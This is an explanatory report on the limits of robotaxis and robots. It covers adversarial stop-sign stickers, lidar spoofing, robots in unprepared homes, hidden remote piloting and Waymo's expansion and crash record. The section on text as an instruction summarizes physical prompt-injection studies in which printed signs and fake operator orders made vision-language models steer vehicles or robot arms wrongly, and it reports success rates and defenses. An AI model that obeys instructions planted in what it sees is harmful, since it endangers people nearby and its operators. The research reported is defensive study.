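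A less drastic design would let the car push past only attackers. The car would then have to tell an attacker from a police officer, a drunk person or someone who has collapsed, and a mistake could be fatal. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman after its software misjudged the collision.

A robotaxi that ignored cones would be harder to trap but more dangerous to road crews. In the month that California barred Waymo from its freeways for entering closed lanes, the company was also dealing with a man in Denver who used cones to trap its cars. To handle both situations, the software has to judge who placed the cones and why, or ask a remote worker to look.

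On September 20, 2026, a Waymo drove through a Denver street market while vendors were setting up, although barricades were supposed to keep cars out. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo vehicle drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market* gives two accounts of how it got in. The organizers said it drove around the barricades, while a local television station reported that people had moved them aside for vendors and that the Waymo followed a vendor's vehicle past a "Road Closed" sign. Nobody was hurt, but the market hadn't yet opened to the public.

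Sometimes a car should push through an obstacle. In San Diego that November, a Waymo became stranded on trolley tracks with the crossing gates down and a train approaching. It reversed through one of the gates and got clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. The gate was damaged, but no collision with the train was reported. The car shouldn't have been on the tracks, but once it was there, breaking the gate was clearly better than waiting, because the danger of staying was obvious and the obstacle was a piece of equipment rather than a person.

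Passengers might be safer if a robotaxi could pull away slowly when they are in danger and the road ahead is clear, as a human driver would. In the San Francisco attacks that Hoodline lists, the cars stopped and stayed put when people came close, but someone beating on a side window isn't necessarily in the car's path. Pulling away wouldn't help when an attacker stands in front of the car or has covered its sensors. The car would also have to keep track of a person right beside it, who might be holding on to a door handle or fall toward the wheels.

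## Can altered signs or signals mislead the machine?

Altered signs and false sensor signals can mislead driverless cars and robots in tests, but methods that worked in the laboratory have mostly failed on production cars. Machines steered by vision-language models may also obey written text in the scene, which is a newer weakness. There seems to be no public record of anyone causing a robotaxi crash in any of these ways, and the nearest case is a man who stopped Waymo cars with a T-shirt.

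Deceiving a car means making its software wrong about its surroundings, so that it reports a speed limit where there is a stop sign, or a truck on an empty road. When a car is merely blocked, by a person at the bumper or by cones as in Denver, the software correctly detects what is there. Deception can be worse because the car may drive through a junction instead of staying put, and it won't call for remote assistance if its software reports nothing unusual.

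### Why a few stickers can matter

A vision system trained on labeled images learns to use any visual feature that separates stop signs from other signs, whether or not a person would use it. It combines thousands of pixel values into a score for each kind of sign and reports the kind with the highest score. A slight change to one pixel hardly affects the scores, but slight changes to thousands of pixels can add up if they all shift the scores toward the same wrong sign. The system may then report that sign even though a person would still recognize the right one. On a real sign, the changes must also be large enough for a camera to record.

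In the best-known demonstration, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their software misread the sign in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

The team had built that software and had full access to it. The software was also a classifier, which only has to name a sign in an image already cropped to it, whereas a detector must first find the sign in the whole scene. A reply from the same year stated its finding in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues answered that they had since extended their method to a detector.

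### False returns

Lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections. If a pulse returns after time *t*, and *c* is the speed of light, the distance to the object is:

*d* = *ct*/2

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse, so a return after 100 nanoseconds puts an object 15 meters away. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that false light reaches the sensor through the same channel as a real reflection, and the sensor registers it as one. Radar measures distance with radio waves in much the same way, and a satellite receiver calculates its position from the timing of radio signals, so both have a similar weakness.

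A false sensor reading causes harm only if it gets through the rest of the system. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and traces how each error affects later stages. For example, a false object has to be close to make a car brake hard at once, and the paper reports that objects within 5 meters are still difficult to fake against modern lidar and good detection software. But later stages can also make an error worse. Software that predicts where other vehicles will go may predict a collision with a false object at medium range.

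### Tests on cars that people can buy

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test of such attacks on production cars. The researchers used three published methods to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cameras of four 2023 and 2024 models, all from leading brands in the American market. They drove the cars past the signs at 5 mph, three times for each setup, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons.

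Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two worked every time, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where the methods were tested on research models other than the ones used to design them.

Memory is one likely reason. Three of the four cars stored a sign once they had detected it and kept it until they passed its location. When the researchers showed these cars a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, the cars still registered it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, while a false sign needs to work only once. Suppose there are *n* such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others:

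P(real sign stays hidden) = *p*ⁿ

P(false sign registers) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a camera looks for a sign at ten independent moments, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment will hide it at all ten only 35% of the time. A false sign that works just 10% of the time at each moment will fool the system at least once 65% of the time. In practice the moments aren't independent, since whatever fools the camera at 20 meters may well fool it at 15. But Wang and colleagues found a similar drop when they rescored earlier work on attacks to account for the system's memory. Some methods with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the software.

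Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the only car that the altered signs fooled had this kind of memory, and they never fooled the one car without it in 18 runs. The production cars also run different software from the research models, which may matter more. The researchers judged success by what each car displayed to its driver, so the results don't show how a robotaxi would respond.

Other tests of whole systems have had mixed results. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites one study in which attacks that caused misdetection over 70% of the time could still leave the car's driving unchanged. In another, patches on the road surface made automated lane-centering systems leave the lane before a driver could have reacted.

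Robots that use a single model to turn camera images into movements may have fewer later stages to catch an error. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) added a patterned square to simulated scenes of a robot arm handling objects. This cut the success rate of the model used to design the pattern from 95.5% to 32.5%. A random pattern lowered it to about 62%, so roughly half the drop came from having something unfamiliar in view. The attack also carried over, though only in simulation, to a second model that had played no part in the design. The designed pattern cut that model's success rate from 99% to about 37%, while a random one barely affected it.

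### Text that works as an instruction

A robot with a vision-language model can read labels and signs, which is often useful. But the words in the camera image go into the same model as the operator's command, and the model may follow those words too, which security researchers call prompt injection.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a small robot vehicle to test whether a printed sign could mislead a model. They parked another vehicle directly in front of the robot, so the correct command was to stop, and had the model choose a command from onboard camera images. GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in about 4% of cases without a sign and in 88% to 93% with a sign telling it to go on. In one case, its written explanation mentioned the risk of a collision but gave the sign as the reason to proceed. InternVL, an open model, chose wrongly in 17% of cases without a sign and in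 42% to 54% with one.

The same team simulated a drone that had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until the team put a sign on the other roof, and then it chose the debris-covered one in 92% of runs. But in a driving test, the model ignored two plain signs and stopped for pedestrians.

Text misleads a machine less often when the machine can't read it clearly. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) used text to misdirect a ground vehicle in 80% to 98% of physical tests, depending on which of six models steered it. When the text was 5 meters away, the rate fell to between 5% and 36%.

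A model can also read a note and disregard it. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) showed three models photographs of a robot arm's workspace and asked them to plan how to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. Printed notes on the table redirected 27.0% of GPT-4o's plans, 29.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 5.0% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. Notes worded like ordinary labels never worked, but fake orders from an operator or a safety system worked in more than half of the trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

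The researchers split the success rate into two parts:

P(plan redirected) ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model obeys it, once mentioned)

GPT-4o mentioned the notes 35.1% of the time and obeyed them in 76.7% of those cases, or about 27% overall. Qwen mentioned them 24.2% of the time and obeyed them in 20.7% of those cases, or about 5% overall. The main difference is that Qwen seldom obeyed the notes it mentioned. These models are now several generations old. Newer ones probably read signs better, which could make them easier to misdirect, but they may also be better at judging which signs to obey.

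Misleading text aimed at one robot can also change what its teammates do. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, found this effect in simulated kitchen robots that shared one planning model. Planning for each robot separately reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The researchers put the text directly into the robot's observations, so no camera had to read it. *GridDriver* (2026) also used direct text input and found that telling a driving model the way was clear lengthened its planned path, even when the way was blocked.

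Commercial robotaxis may be less exposed to this for now because, according to Ling and colleagues, vision-language models are still too slow for most safety-critical driving decisions and mainly have a supporting role.

### What the defenses cost

A second type of sensor helps most against false objects. If the lidar detects a truck but the camera shows an empty road, the software can discount the lidar reading. But designers have to decide what the car does when its sensors conflict. If it brakes whenever either sensor detects an object, fooling one is enough to stop it. If it brakes only when both detect an object, fooling one is enough to hide a real object. Lidar is also little help with stickers on a stop sign, because it measures the panel's shape and position much better than its printed face.

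A detailed map can make up for an unreadable sign. If the map shows a stop sign at the corner, the car can stop there even if its camera misses or misreads the sign. This doesn't work for temporary signs, such as those for the ramp closures in Phoenix. It also requires the car to locate itself correctly, and *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes lidar spoofing that targets a self-driving car's estimate of its own position.

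Memory helps protect a machine against attacks that hide signs, but it makes attacks that show false signs more effective. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account in comparing two attacks from the same earlier paper, the one that showed a false sign succeeded two to five times as often as the one that hid a sign.

For written text, Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defenses. The table gives the share of plans that the notes still redirected.

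| Defense | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Have the model check the plan in a separate query | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Mask all text before the model receives the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of these made the models worse at sorting fruit, but sorting fruit doesn't require reading. A robot that fetches medicine has to read the label. Ling and colleagues tried masking only suspicious words, which kept more of the useful signs but let more attacks through.

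A machine could also accept instructions only from known people. Burbano and colleagues think this could work in a household but not on a public street, where a stranger with a sign may be a road worker with a legitimate warning. A car that ignored every improvised signal would be dangerous too, as the collision that led to Waymo's recall over hand-directed traffic suggests.

### The stop-sign T-shirt

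In 2024, Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, got Waymo cars to stop by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reports no injury or damage. Some viewers objected that the car may have stopped because Carr seemed about to step into the road. According to Carscoops, the car still stopped when he tried again from the sidewalk. That makes the shirt the likelier cause. However, a few videos aren't a controlled test, and a car might also stop for someone at the curb.

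If the shirt was the cause, the camera system recognized the stop sign on it more or less correctly. The mistake was to treat it as a sign that applied to traffic. Waymo's map presumably had no stop sign at that spot, but the car can't ignore every sign that isn't on the map, because it has to obey the ones that crossing guards and road crews hold up.

Standing in front of a robotaxi is an easier way to stop it than altering signs or signals, which may be why nobody seems to have tried anything more elaborate in public. Hiding a real sign would be more dangerous and harder to discover afterward. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs, with no evidence of tampering. If someone had altered those signs, the cars' records might have looked much the same, and investigators would probably have had to examine the signs to find out.

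## How well do robots work in places nobody prepared?

Robots can now do simple chores in homes that are new to them, and the better ones succeed most of the time. They do worse when the chore is also new, and in simulated tests, moving the camera or rearranging the table can cut a good model's success rate by more than a third. The humanoid robots that companies have begun sending into homes still depend heavily on remote operators. Machines that only have to fly or travel over ground have progressed further in unprepared places, partly because their owners can accept losing a few.

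Here, "unprepared" means that nobody mapped the place, marked it or collected training data in it for the robot. An unprepared place can still have some structure, as every home does.

### From camera images to movements

Most of the robots in these tests run on vision-language-action models. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the American company Physical Intelligence. It controls a wheeled robot with two arms and a torso that moves up and down. The model takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "put away the dishes". It first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate". Then it produces the movements for the next second as 50 steps, each a list of 18 or 19 numbers for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. No other software plans a path or checks for collisions.

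If *o* is what the robot senses, *ℓ* the instruction, *s* the subtask and *a* the movements, the model works in two stages:

P(*a*, *s* | *o*, *ℓ*) = P(*s* | *o*, *ℓ*) × P(*a* | *o*, *s*)

The robot's movements depend on the subtask, not directly on the original instruction. A robot can therefore move skillfully and still make no progress if it keeps choosing the wrong subtask. Black and colleagues saw robots open and close a drawer several times while putting things away.

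The model learns to move mainly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records their commands and the camera images. Training then adjusts the model until it gives a high probability to the commands people chose. Making the recordings is slow. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job" (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day using a robot to pour the same cup of coffee.

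Developers therefore look for cheaper data. For π0.5, Physical Intelligence had only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including robot arms fixed in place in other homes, laboratory robots and captioned pictures from the web. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi went further and used no robots in the first stage of training. Instead, people recorded over 100,000 hours of data with handheld grippers and cameras in homes, offices, shops and factories. Xiaomi then used about 10,000 more hours of recordings, mostly from real robots, to train the model to move robot arms and follow ordinary instructions.

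### Tidying a home for the first time

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that had contributed no training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each chore. The team reports consistent success, but the scores include partial credit. The sink task has four dishes and eight points, one for picking up each dish and one for putting it in the sink, so a score of 75% could mean that three dishes reached the sink and the fourth never left the counter. The chores also appeared in the training data, so only the rooms and objects were new.

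A more informative experiment trained versions of the model on mobile-robot recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the amount of data the same so that only the variety of locations changed. Average scores on four chores in mock kitchens and bedrooms generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a comparison version trained on the test rooms themselves.

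Nobody had to prepare the test rooms, because the model had been trained on data from about a hundred other places. But the other sources of data were also essential. Without them, even a model trained on data from the test rooms did much worse.

In another test, the robot had to pick one named object out of five and put it in a drawer or a sink. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a company post about the same work, reports a success rate of 83% for familiar kinds of object and 94% for kinds missing from the robot recordings, such as a funnel and safety goggles. Unfamiliar objects are unlikely to be easier in general, so the gap probably comes from the team's choice of objects or from chance. The rate for new objects dropped to 74% without web data and to 31% without the recordings from fixed arms in other homes.

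The robot still had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, cabinets that were physically hard to open and spills hidden behind its own arm.

A year later, Physical Intelligence released π0.7, which it had tested in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to the model (*π0.7*, 2026). The robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, and π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. Across all the experiments, success rates were often above 90% for tasks from the training data. They were 60% to 80% for new tasks and for familiar tasks on a robot that had no training data for them.

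These rates compound over a list of chores. If a robot succeeds at each chore 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets through ten without a failure 35% of the time. At 70% per chore, it does so less than 3% of the time.

One way to test whether a robot does more than replay its training is to ask for the opposite of what it learned. In π0.7's training data, robots always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a dish bin. When researchers told π0.7 to swap the bins, it did far better than its predecessors, which tended to stick to the old pattern. π0.7 had also learned to move food from the fridge to the microwave, but it could do the reverse only with help from a second model that generated pictures of the goal.

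π0.7 also folded shirts on a pair of large industrial arms, although the company had no recordings of anyone folding laundry with them. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who steered the same arms by remote control and had never folded shirts with them either, succeeded 80.6% of the time. On this task, the arms may be holding back performance as much as the model is.

Longer jobs are harder. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a robot told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer did part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, and the company could then use those spoken instructions to train it to do the job alone. Staff later searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, so the appliance wasn't entirely new to the robot. *π0.7* acknowledges that it is hard to tell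 which tasks are unseen in data this large. This makes the 60% to 80% figure difficult to interpret.

Variety in the data seems to matter more than the size of the model. Removing the most varied fifth of π0.7's robot data hurt its performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. Xiaomi found that its models predicted movements more accurately when trained on more of a 20,000-hour set of recordings, while making the models bigger helped less. Models that predicted movements more accurately also did better later on real robots in unfamiliar rooms.

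Simulated kitchens are still difficult. On *RoboCasa365*, which includes the croissant task described earlier, Xiaomi's model set a record of just over 57%. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) covered only 20 tasks in which the robot has to move around the kitchen as well as handle things. Xiaomi's model succeeded in 45% of new attempts and π0.5 in 4%. The paper's own system, which combines a robot model with an AI agent, reached 49%. The 4% is consistent with π0.5's results in real homes, because those tests gave partial credit and used chores and robots that it had trained on.

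### What happens when the camera moves

When a robot fails in a new home, it is hard to tell why, because the home differs in many ways at once from the ones the robot trained in. Simulated benchmarks let researchers change one thing at a time.

The usual starting point is LIBERO, a benchmark of four sets of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. Models have nearly solved it. The model in *NF-VLA* (2026) completed 1,967 of 2,000 attempts (98.35%), and the paper reports 96.85% for π0.5. But *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% largely reflect rote memorization, because the benchmark tests models on their training tasks with barely noticeable changes. A model could pass by repeating the movements it learned for each scene.

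*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests robot models on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. According to *DIVA* (2026), there are 10,030 versions, and each changes one of seven things, such as the camera angle, the wording of the instruction or the layout of objects. A changed layout may mean an extra object on the table or a target in a different place. Under the official rules, models train only on the ordinary LIBERO recordings and get one attempt at each version.

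The table compares success rates after each change for two older models that *LIBERO-Plus* tested and two models from 2026: MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, and the model in *ΔWAM*.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8% | 56.4% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Arm's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| Wording | 23.0% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
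| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% | 82.1% | 58.4% |

ΔWAM scored 98.2% before any change. It lost about 2 points when the arm started in a different position, 37 when the camera moved and 40 when the layout changed. The newer models are far more robust than OpenVLA, but neither is better than the other at everything.

π0.5 scores 84.6% across all the changes, according to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). That paper's own model is an extreme case. It scored about 89% on the original tasks and lost less than 2 points to changes in lighting, background or image quality. A new layout brought it down to 67.3%, and a moved camera brought it down to 9.8%.

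*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* offers an explanation. A shadow across the table changes the image but not how the arm should move. If the camera or the arm starts somewhere else, the correct movement for a given image changes too. In the terms used earlier, the shadow is a covariate shift, while the moved camera is closer to a concept shift.

A model that never trained on the tasks has less to memorize. In *MotorMind* (2026), a general vision-language model steered a simulated arm without training on the tasks. It succeeded in 66.7% of ordinary attempts and 53.8% of altered ones. OpenVLA-OFT, which had trained on the tasks, succeeded in 51.2% of the same altered attempts.

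Physical robots can fail often even under familiar conditions. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) is a benchmark that other laboratories can rebuild with real equipment. In one rebuilt setup, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, attempted eight tasks and succeeded in 8 of 40 attempts under familiar conditions and 4 of 40 under changed ones. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance, so the low success rate under familiar conditions is the more informative result.

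Scores also depend on how researchers run the test and average the results. OpenVLA-OFT's total on LIBERO-Plus is 69.6% if every attempt counts equally and 71.4% if every kind of change counts equally, and papers quote both. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) examines this problem more broadly by varying the instructions, the object positions and how the robot carries out its predicted movements. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests seven models with and without changes on the same software, which at least makes the before-and-after comparison fair.

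### How far to trust each kind of test

Tests in real homes are more direct evidence, but they are small. If a robot succeeds in eight of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Real homes are also awkward places to run experiments. *SimVLA* (2026) tested a simulation-trained robot in a mock kitchen on five tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The test in a real home used two of those tasks and ten attempts.

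The company that makes the model often runs the test and picks the homes. Such a test can show that a robot sometimes works in a place nobody prepared, but not how often it would work in a home chosen at random.

The simulated benchmarks have the opposite strengths. They provide thousands of attempts and isolate the cause of a failure, but in a real home the changes occur together. If each change in the table reduced ΔWAM's chance of success by the same proportion whether or not the others were present, all five together would lower it from 98% to about 29%. This figure doesn't predict how a household robot would perform, because a model trained on a hundred homes has been exposed to many more camera angles and layouts than one trained only on LIBERO.

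In both kinds of test, researchers also reset the scene before each attempt, whereas a robot in a home has to deal with anything it dropped earlier.

### Who is doing the steering

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sends humanoid robots to clean people's homes. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, calls the service a bet that humanoids can succeed in cluttered, unpredictable homes where earlier automation struggled. A person operates each robot from a central location with some help from AI, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *You can hire these humanoid robots to clean your home* (2026).

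Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarizes what happened when a reporter for the magazine booked a cleaning without at first mentioning being a reporter. The robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. A second visit went more smoothly, but the robot knocked things over and left taps dripping.

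Remote pilots probably did most or all of the work on both visits. Tau's cofounder, Cornelia Weinzierl, said the robot could already vacuum and mop by itself. For many other jobs, such as making a bed, the pilot performs the motions and the robot copies them.

The first visit is therefore poor evidence about AI. Weinzierl blamed the stalls on heat, which had shut down the pilot's equipment. A remotely piloted robot depends on that equipment and the connection, much as a robotaxi depends on its radio link. The dripping taps are more revealing because, if a person was steering at the time, the claws and cameras were probably as much at fault as any software, and a better model wouldn't fix those.

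Tau is open about its pilots, but other companies' demonstrations can make robots look more autonomous than they are. 1X launched its home robot, Neo, as ready for consumers while a person off to the side steered it, according to the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, says in the same article that most humanoids on show are remotely controlled or limited to specific paths and chores. The $20,000 Neo also comes with a remote "Expert Mode", according to AI Productivity's *MIT Investigation*.

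Robots with a single job at a fixed workplace need much less help. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that one of its models, running on a robot from Ultra, packed customer orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports 92% autonomy for a laundry-folding robot from another company, Weave.

If both figures are shares of working time, remote staff would steer the packing robot for about 17 minutes in an eight-hour day and the laundry robot for about 38. One person could in principle supervise 28 packing robots or 12 laundry robots, provided that no two needed help at once. The San Francisco power cut showed the problems that can arise when many machines need help at the same time.

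These are the companies' own figures, and the packing result covers a single shift. The sites were also not entirely new to the model. When Physical Intelligence added recordings from Weave's robots to the early training, staff had to step in half as often per load of laundry.

### Crossing open ground

Robots that only have to travel are ahead of robots that have to handle objects. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a 2026 review of what robots can do, finds that traveling robots already deliver food in several cities and inspect infrastructure in remote places with high reliability. Most handling and assembly remains in the laboratory. One likely reason is that tasks such as washing dishes require a robot to touch objects in the right way, whereas traveling mostly requires it to avoid contact.

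The best-known advance in driverless off-road vehicles came in two prize races that DARPA, the American military research agency, held in the Mojave Desert. In 2004, the best entry covered less than 8 of about 150 miles. The next year, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The organizers had partly prepared the desert by giving each team a list of GPS coordinates to follow and keeping the public away.

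Legs help where wheels get stuck, but walking on two legs is difficult. Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026) describes an era when robots fell on their faces. They fall much less now, but, as the title suggests, smaller difficulties remain. Four-legged robots are more stable, and companies already use them to inspect industrial sites.

Robots need the least preparation in the air, because a drone above the rooftops meets few obstacles. It still relies on outside systems, mainly satellite positioning and a radio link to its pilot. In a war the enemy can jam both, so armed forces have a strong reason to let the drone do more by itself. In the war in Ukraine, some small attack drones can use onboard software to keep following a target after jamming cuts off the pilot.

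### Machines that can be lost

An attack drone of this kind doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose a machine succeeds with probability *p*, a success is worth *V* and a failure costs *L*. By the same reasoning as in the flood example, using the machine pays off on average when:

*p* > *L* / (*V* + *L*)

Some invented values show how much the required success rate can vary:

| Job | Value of success | Cost of failure | Success rate needed |
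|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap drone attacks a target | $20,000 | $1,000 | 5% |
| Robot vacuum cleans a room | $2 | $1 | 33% |
| Robot carries a pan of hot oil | $1 | $1,000 | 99.9% |
| Car takes a passenger across town | $20 | $1,000,000 | 99.998% |

On these figures, an army could use a drone that fails nine times out of ten, but a taxi company would have to stop using a car that crashed badly once in 10,000 trips.

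Household robots fit this pattern. Robot vacuums and lawn mowers are a $10 billion market despite their narrow abilities, according to Epoch AI. People do little to prepare a house for a robot vacuum, and if it gets stuck under the sofa, someone pulls it out. Epoch AI also places laundry folding and tidying closest to real use in homes, and cooking much further off. A kitchen has the same structure whether a robot is tidying or cooking in it, but cooking is harder in several ways. One reason Epoch AI gives is that timing mistakes can't be undone and the worst are dangerous.

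Slowness is another failure that people can tolerate in a home robot. Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically three to ten times slower than humans, but this matters little if the owner is out.

Dropping a parcel usually does little harm, but warehouse robots still need to be reliable because they handle so many items. The picking robots that companies have put to work in warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time, according to Epoch AI's interviews with roboticists. A robot that handled 5,000 items a day with an 80% success rate would leave 1,000 for people to sort out, while one with a 99% success rate would leave 50. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows items, works in an area without people and calls a person when it can't complete a task. The structured environment keeps these calls few enough for the staff to answer.

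Robotaxis are the reverse case. They have very little room for error, and they can operate anyway partly because their surroundings are highly structured, which makes failures less frequent. A humanoid in a stranger's home works in less structured surroundings than a robotaxi and has less room for error than a robot vacuum, which may help explain why it still has a human pilot.

The formula also counts only the losses that whoever deploys the robot cares about. An army can write off a $1,000 drone, but if the drone's software follows the wrong vehicle, the people inside could be hurt or killed. So a robot may be used in an unprepared place because it rarely fails, or because its failures harm people who had no say in deploying it.

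## What moves the limits outward?

Robotaxis have spread to new places because the cars drive better, companies prepare maps and other data for them, and people step in when a car gets stuck. Only better driving clearly reduces what a car needs from its surroundings. Maps and staff mostly make the car depend on the company's preparation and help instead, and the company has to pay for much of that again in each new city.

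### How far Waymo has spread

Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports over 400,000 for February 2026, and by November there were more than half a million. Growth has slowed, from 25-fold in two years to about double in the next year and a half. eWeek had expected a million rides a week by early 2026 if the earlier pace held.

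Waymo counted 13 operating areas in November, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Other counts reach 14 or 15, partly because some list San José separately from San Francisco. In a September breakdown reproduced in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), the areas range from 50 square miles in cities such as Dallas to 350 in Phoenix and total about 1,600. In late October, Waymo (2026) announced nearly 250 more square miles across five cities, and its Las Vegas area covers another 24. Together, these areas make up about 0.05% of US land, though a much larger share of the US population lives there. The service doesn't cover any city in full, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026).

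Waymo opened freeways to passengers in November 2025, later than city streets. When it paused freeway rides a year later, it was offering them in five of its 13 service areas. Waymo has to do separate work for each city. In August 2026, about six months after it began carrying passengers on Dallas streets, it described driverless testing on the city's freeways as "the final step" before offering them to the public.

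Among weather conditions, snow is the clearest gap in robotaxi service. In late 2025 Waymo announced plans for San Diego, Las Vegas and Detroit in one blog post, which also mentioned tests in heavier snow in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Stocktwits' *Waymo To Launch Robotaxi Services In San Diego, Las Vegas, Detroit* quotes the post. Waymo now carries passengers in San Diego and Las Vegas, but it had not opened in Detroit by October 2026. It opened in Denver, its first market with regular heavy snow, in September 2026, and the first winter of public service there has only begun.

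Snow can't explain every gap in service, though. Waymo's list of current and prospective cities includes Seattle and Portland, which have mild winters but also did not have service yet. Every place on the list is a large city.

Getting permission to operate can also take longer than preparing to operate. California's DMV approved a wider operating domain for Waymo, including San Diego and Sacramento, on November 21, 2025. Waymo then needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the commission gave its approval on August 14, 2026. Waymo opened in San Diego 18 days later. The nine months between the two approvals may not have delayed the San Diego opening, because Waymo opened in Denver and Tampa on the same day, and neither city required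 California's permission. Sacramento had the same approval as San Diego but didn't open that day.

### What the crash record covers

Waymo's comparison with human drivers is the best evidence on how well the cars drive. It covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
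|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, since a mile in a dense downtown is riskier than a mile in a suburb.

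Police never hear about some injury crashes. The federal estimate is 32%, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them:

corrected rate = reported rate / (1 − 0.32)

Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%, which is still very large. The serious-injury figure is favorable even without such a correction, but it rests on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately.

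Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. Front-to-rear crashes, which include other drivers running into the back of a Waymo, make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects that the software and vehicles keep changing. As Sataua reports his argument, today's technology may differ from the technology that drove many of the miles in Waymo's record. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, and that splitting the record into short periods would leave too few crashes to compare.

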